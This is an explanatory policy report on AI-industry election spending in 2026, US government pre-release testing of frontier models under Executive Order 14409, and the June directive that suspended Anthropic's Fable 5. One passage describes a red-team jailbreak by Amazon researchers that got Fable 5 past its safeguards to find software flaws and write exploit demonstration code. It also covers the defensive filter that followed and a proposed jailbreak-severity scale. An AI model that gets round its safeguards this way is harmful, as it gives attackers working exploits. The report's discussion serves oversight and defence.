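The companies and investors with the most at stake also tried to influence who would write the federal law, largely through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few leading executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups connected to the industry.

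Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrode state laws. The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The theory that venture investors speak for start-ups against the leading laboratories does not fit this case well, because Andreessen and Horowitz funded the same campaign as the president of a leading laboratory.

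Public First, the rival network, wanted stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a connected non-profit, on condition that the money not go towards elections. Such a condition has limited force, because the gift can free other donors' money for elections.

Their largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without gaining a seat for its policies.

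Both networks were more cautious after that. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest exception was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

Estimates of total spending differ. The tracker that Gage used showed $72.3 million by 6 November. The groups that wanted more regulation, which complained about Big Tech's money, spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side, which had most of the famous donors, spent $27.9 million. Stan cited another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

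Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centres with helping them in important races, and voters in ten states opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. One poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cautioned that more voters named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Most Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost, so the results are better evidence of the swing against that party than of opinion on preemption, an issue few voters were asked to judge. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gave a widely quoted count in which crypto and AI committees together had lost nine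 of the first twelve competitive races called. That count is even harder to apply to AI, because the crypto industry had supplied most of the committees' money.

By early December Congress had passed neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, and Trump can veto any that pass. A law that overrides state AI laws will therefore probably need safety duties strong enough to win Democratic support but light enough for Trump, who spent 2025 removing such duties, to sign.

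## Government testing of frontier models before release

While Congress debated licences and preemption, the executive branch made agreements with individual AI companies. In 2023 the companies promised to test their own models. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with officials over who could use their newest models and when.

### From promises to testing agreements

On 21 July 2023, two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test new models before release with help from outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and publish what each model could and could not safely do. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September. Each company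 judged its own compliance. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so they would not have applied to a start-up's weaker model.

On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, study their abilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements. The institute had no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

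The Trump administration kept this arrangement under a new name. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. But on 5 May 2026 CAISI extended its testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Buchanan had counted xAI among the institute's partners in early 2025, but Commerce did not announce an agreement with the company until May 2026.

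By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Meta was the main developer that had not joined, and Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House pressed it to do so in June.

### Executive Order 14409

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House drafted an order that would give the government 90 days to examine models with similar hacking abilities before their release. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed a version that limited the examination period to 30 days.

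The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August to set up the following process:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency build classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
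2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

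The order adds that nothing in this process authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. The process also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

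Trump's order relies on tests of a model's abilities, whereas Biden's used training compute. Testing abilities tracks danger more closely and would catch a small distilled model that a compute threshold misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that rules based on ability give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Government testing partly solves that problem, and Tillipman points out that the order lets the NSA director designate a model even if its developer never asked for the designation.

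*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order ruled out "an FDA for AI" while building the measuring system that a mandatory regime would need. But the order provided no new money. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million and needed $84 million a year to carry out the Action Plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

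### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

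Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

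By NTIA's marginal-risk test, that jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers already had, but a later one might add more. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, they might have nearly the same model as Mythos 5. The government had published neither its order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether it knew of a more serious problem.

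Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used them to bar all foreigners from a product.

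Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted more ordinary programming work. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for their research.

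### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before releasing it on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited the initial release to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* made the weaker claim that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wider release but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". It opened the model to everyone about two weeks later.

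### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that government testing amounts to licensing. Conner argued that the administration was setting the standards, choosing who got models early and deciding when the public could have them, without a law from Congress. Companies could decline to take part, but they had all seen what happened to Anthropic.

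OpenAI's experience fits this account fairly well. It was already working with officials before the directive, so fear of export controls cannot explain all its cooperation. But it had expected a staggered release at most, and had not expected the government to approve each customer. That restriction came two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models.

Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement, described how federal purchasing could indirectly pressure developers to have their models tested. The leading developers all want to sell to federal agencies. An agency that cannot judge a model's cyber abilities may prefer a bidder whose model has been through the government's tests, and may later require those tests. Federal security checks for cloud services developed similarly, from guidance to a practical condition of selling to the government, and eventually to law. A contractor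 can pass such a condition on to its own suppliers, including a start-up that never deals with the government directly.

The companies also knew that the government, as their customer, could retaliate. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute had led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the government to order agencies to stop using the company's technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

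The administration answered that the process was voluntary, as the order says. After OpenAI announced the wider release of GPT-5.6, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Unlike Biden, President Trump had not used the Defense Production Act. The government has also not claimed a general power to stop a model's release.

Executive Order 14409 does not by itself create a licensing rule. The June directive came much closer to one. If Just Security was right about the directive's legal basis, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users, although the requirement came after the release. The government got much the same result for GPT-5.6 through a request.

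Anthropic and OpenAI had to accept delay without the criteria, deadline and way to appeal that a statutory licence would at least provide. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted.

### The framework nobody outside has seen

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing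 to release information about it. No public version had appeared by early December.

### What secrecy does to competition

When rules are missing, a large developer can compensate by talking to the officials who make the decisions. Altman met White House officials about GPT-5.6 in early June and discussed it with Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic spent ten weeks working with two White House offices, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies. The companies could also influence the rules themselves. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the government was negotiating its release standards with the industry. A new developer with thirty employees would struggle to get the same access to officials.

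Such a developer would also struggle to plan. Under Biden's order, it could calculate whether it would have to report before spending anything. Under Trump's order, it can ask the government about a model already in development, but it can't see the threshold or demand an explanation of the result. Investors would have to allow for a delay that nobody can estimate.

The government has a reason to keep its test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. This is a much weaker reason to hide how long a review takes or how to challenge a mistake.

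The cost of delay is easier to estimate than it was in 2023. The start-up in the earlier licensing example spends $20 million a month and has no income apart from its one model. A full 30-day review would cost it about $20 million, and a further two weeks of limited release about $9 million. The total of about $29 million is roughly half the cost of the three-month wait assumed earlier, but still a serious loss for the company. Anthropic, by contrast, kept selling its older models while Fable 5 was offline.

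Early access can also distort competition among customers. For two weeks, about 20 companies could build with GPT-5.6 while their competitors could not. If one of them sold security software, it could improve its product before a rival start-up had tried the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Conner imagined a president giving a new model to one political party before an election, or withholding it from a company that competed with his family's investments. He offered no evidence that either had happened, but a secret process would make such abuses difficult to discover.

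The August exemption favours developers of American open-weight models, who do not have to negotiate a release. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, since users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than they can jailbreak Fable 5. It is also less dependable than it looks, because the administration can change the unpublished framework without telling anyone.

Most start-ups build on other companies' models and will never train a covered one. The main danger for them is suddenly losing a supplier, as every business using Fable 5 did on 12 June.

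### How the predictions of 2023 fared

Andreessen had warned of a government-protected cartel. So far, the review is known to have delayed releases only by Anthropic and OpenAI, and none by smaller start-ups. Anthropic's rivals, large and small, could try to win its customers while its best models were unavailable. But the process is only a few months old, and few models from small developers have come close to the level of hacking ability that worries officials.

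Howard's prediction has held up better. He expected safety rules to give people inside a few companies full use of powerful models while everyone else waited for a restricted service. Mythos 5 and, briefly, the first release of GPT-5.6 followed that pattern. Government pressure was only part of the cause, because Anthropic had begun restricting Mythos on its own initiative.

Supporters of licensing can claim that events proved the need for oversight before release, since even an administration committed to deregulation ended up wanting it. But the process falls well short of what they proposed. Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards in place before enforcement, but in June 2026 the government enforced without an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. A source told Axios that such a standard might have avoided the export controls. Altman had wanted independent experts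 to check the results, but the order doesn't provide for any. Blumenthal's warning about agencies without scientific expertise still applies. Kevin Frazier told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

### Proposed replacements

Both companies affected by the June events asked for more predictability. OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases" but did not specify special treatment for small developers. Anthropic wanted Congress to let the government block unsafe models under clear, transparent rules applied equally to all frontier developers. Conner would add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Small developers would benefit from published rules and a right of appeal, provided Congress exempted models without dangerous abilities.

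Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A public scale would help a new developer judge how officials might react to a flaw in its model, but the developer's largest competitors would have written it.

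Two proposals would keep government testing but divide up the work. Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common method for accredited outside assessors to apply, while the NSA supplied classified information about threats. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that research centres already working for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's judgements, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. More assessors could shorten the wait for developers without political connections. The assessors in the Federation's plan would not depend on money from the companies they examined, whereas accredited private assessors might charge fees, which would burden small firms more.

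Hassabis's proposed standards body would move much of the testing to the industry, under government supervision, and would exempt lesser models from start-ups and universities. Axios compared it to the regulator of American stockbrokers, which reserves some board seats for small firms and has its rules overseen by a federal agency. Without similar protections for smaller members, a body funded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could set tests that suited those companies' methods. Developers of open models would find it particularly difficult if the tests were designed on the assumption that a company can monitor its users.

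*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting several private bodies compete to certify developers. The government would license these bodies and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. Developers that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A start-up could choose a certifier that understood small companies or open weights, or stay out and face the ordinary risk of being sued. Staying out would be harder if hospitals, banks and federal agencies began to require a certificate. Certifiers could also be tempted to win customers with easy tests, so the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad test.
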